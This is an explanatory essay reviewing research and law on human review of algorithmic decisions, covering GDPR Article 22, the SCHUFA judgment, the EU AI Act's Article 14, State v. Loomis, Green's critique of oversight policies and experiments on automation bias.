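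In the 2026 trial, adding accuracy figures and traffic lights helped doctors who already had AI training. Information about a particular recommendation can evidently help in ways that general training does not, but providing it requires a system that can identify doubtful recommendations.

Feedback seems to help when the model's mistakes are obvious. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right. On the book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were mostly easy to see, participants who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that participants had learned to ignore the AI. The same feedback did not stop explanations from misleading people on the other two tasks. People who ignore the AI also gain less from its advice, which improved accuracy on book reviews by only about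 2%.

Bail judges get much worse feedback than these participants did. A court could give them regular summaries of outcomes, but only for the defendants they released.

### European rules: from Article 22 to the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

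The article is based on the assumption that a decision involving a human differs in kind from one that doesn't. Read literally, it gives an agency a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the reviewer's involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result (Green 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The right to demand a reviewer also depends on people knowing about it and using it after the decision has already harmed them. Citron raised a similar objection about benefit hearings.

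In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. An applicant who was refused a loan, identified in the case only as OQ, asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

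The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the decision under Article 22, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker and the bank would not have had information about how the score was produced. The court therefore based its ruling on the score's influence rather than on the formal presence of a bank employee.

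Applying that test requires measuring the score's influence, and the court set no percentage. In the case before it, a poor score almost always led to refusal. In other cases, a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not be enough to show influence, since a bank's staff might have reached the same conclusions without the score. A bank would get much better evidence by randomly varying which of two valid scores staff see, as Lee and colleagues did in college admissions.

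### Article 14 and the awareness of bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias". A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

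These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit, education and justice. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 fits the research better than Article 22 because it allows for the possibility that a reviewer with full authority may still defer. But it seems to rest on the assumption that awareness of automation bias helps, which Skitka's training experiment supports only modestly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is first a problem of organisation, and then one of screen design. A reviewer who understands automation bias but has two minutes per file may not have time to act on that knowledge.

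In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were equally likely to follow an AI designed to be fair and one that discriminated. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still had an effect. In its summary of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

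The professionals may not have been careless, because discrimination is often invisible in a single file. If an AI recommends rejecting a woman with average qualifications, the reviewer cannot tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same ones. The pattern appears only across many decisions, so someone has to compare them, and reading each file more attentively would not reveal it.

### The warnings in Wisconsin

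In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but required the reports containing them to include written warnings. The warnings had to say, among other things, that the company kept its method secret, that the scores described groups of similar offenders, that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rated minority offenders too high.

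The court assumed that a judge who reads these warnings will give the score the right weight, but the warnings do not specify that weight. A judge told that the score may be too high for a Black defendant does not know whether to subtract one point, three points or nothing. When Vaccaro and Waldo gave laypeople a similar warning about race, it did not significantly change their accuracy.

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

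The contradiction is only partial, because the court let the score influence other choices, such as the conditions of probation. But the rule depends on judges knowing how a score has affected them. Green and Chen's loan experiment suggests that people may not know this, since participants who saw risk scores did not report giving more weight to risk.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

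Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court decisions and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen, including *Loomis* and documents about the Allegheny tool, stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, which generally meant that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider other information.

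Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Officials are commonly allowed to disagree with the algorithm already, and they often do so when it is right. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Telling people to consider other factors does not stop a score from drawing their attention to risk. In London, police officers judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

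The second part of the argument is that a reviewer makes a doubtful tool seem safe to adopt, and then takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

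Green's evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. Angelova and colleagues' later study of bail judges supports the claim about bad overrides, since most judges did worse than the algorithm. But the Wisconsin judge's decisions were more accurate than the PSA's recommendations, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny staff corrected many errors. These results suggest that whether a reviewer can oversee a tool effectively depends on the tool, the information available and the reviewer, and they do not justify a rule that assumes effective oversight.

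Green does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. Under the proposal, an agency would have to justify a tool before adopting it, in two stages:

- **A written case for the tool.** The agency would first show that the use is acceptable at all and that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It would then test how people use the tool, initially with laypeople and then with practitioners in a laboratory, and plan how to monitor overrides after adoption.
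- **Public approval.** The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with the city council voting on each proposal.

The case for using a tool would have to be stronger the more a decision depends on individual circumstances. Green suggests that machine learning may suit tasks that only require a prediction, but not decisions that weigh a prediction against other aims. This standard would rule out many current uses in bail and sentencing unless tests showed that the tool improved officials' decisions.

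None of the 41 policies required testing how people use a tool before it is adopted. Even so, a short laboratory test cannot show whether officials will tire of a tool's warnings or lose skills over several years. Public approval can also give the same false comfort as a human reviewer, because the vendor of a bad tool can point to the council's vote for it. If tests were required, though, the council would at least have results to read, and its critics could check them.

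### More use, less accuracy

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what a reviewer adds to automated advice. In Zurich, 292 people, most of them students, predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose whether to receive predictions from an algorithm or from another person. The researchers picked nearly identical predictions from the two sources and told participants that the sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the others could adjust it.

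Participants chose the algorithm 73% of the time when they could adjust the prediction and 66% of the time when they could not. They were also more confident in their answers when they could adjust it, but less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentile points with adjustments and 17.4 without.

Reviewers changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not simply approving everything. But they changed the predictions with the largest errors less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an emergency brake.

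That conclusion is fair for this task but may not apply to many others. Participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm did. The worst predictions probably concerned pupils whose results were unusual for their profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that. A teacher who knew the pupil might have caught the error. The loss of accuracy was also small, about 3% of the average error.

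The greater willingness to use the algorithm could outweigh that loss if the alternative is bad enough. Suppose that people who decline the algorithm make predictions with an average error of E. Using the experiment's figures, the average error across everyone would be

- 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × E if nobody can adjust the algorithm's predictions
- 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × E if people can adjust them

Allowing adjustments makes no difference to the overall error when the alternative's average error, E, is about 24. If E is 30, allowing adjustments reduces the overall error from 21.7 to 21.2. If E is 20, it raises the overall error from 18.3 to 18.5. In the experiment, the human predictions were as good as the algorithm's, so using the algorithm more did not improve accuracy.

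### The case for keeping a reviewer

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that treating someone justly as an individual requires human judgement when a decision turns on ethics or context. No rule anticipates every situation. If a claimant missed a deadline because of a week in hospital, a model with no field for hospital stays cannot take that into account, however accurate it is on average, but a human reviewer can consider it and decide whether it is a good enough reason.

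Another argument for human review is that someone should be answerable for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a standard under which a system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Under this argument, the reviewer needs real influence but does not have to be more accurate than the model. The argument therefore does not justify using a reviewer who signs whatever appears on the screen, or one who takes the blame for a tool that managers chose.

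People also want a human reviewer. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, Sele and Chugunova's participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may have been willing to accept a small loss of accuracy, or they may not have known about the loss, since they received no feedback on their predictions.

Another defence of human review is that many of the least favourable experiments gave reviewers only the information the model already had, whereas officials at work often have more. But most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used such information badly, so an agency using this defence would still need to check whether its reviewers' overrides improve decisions.
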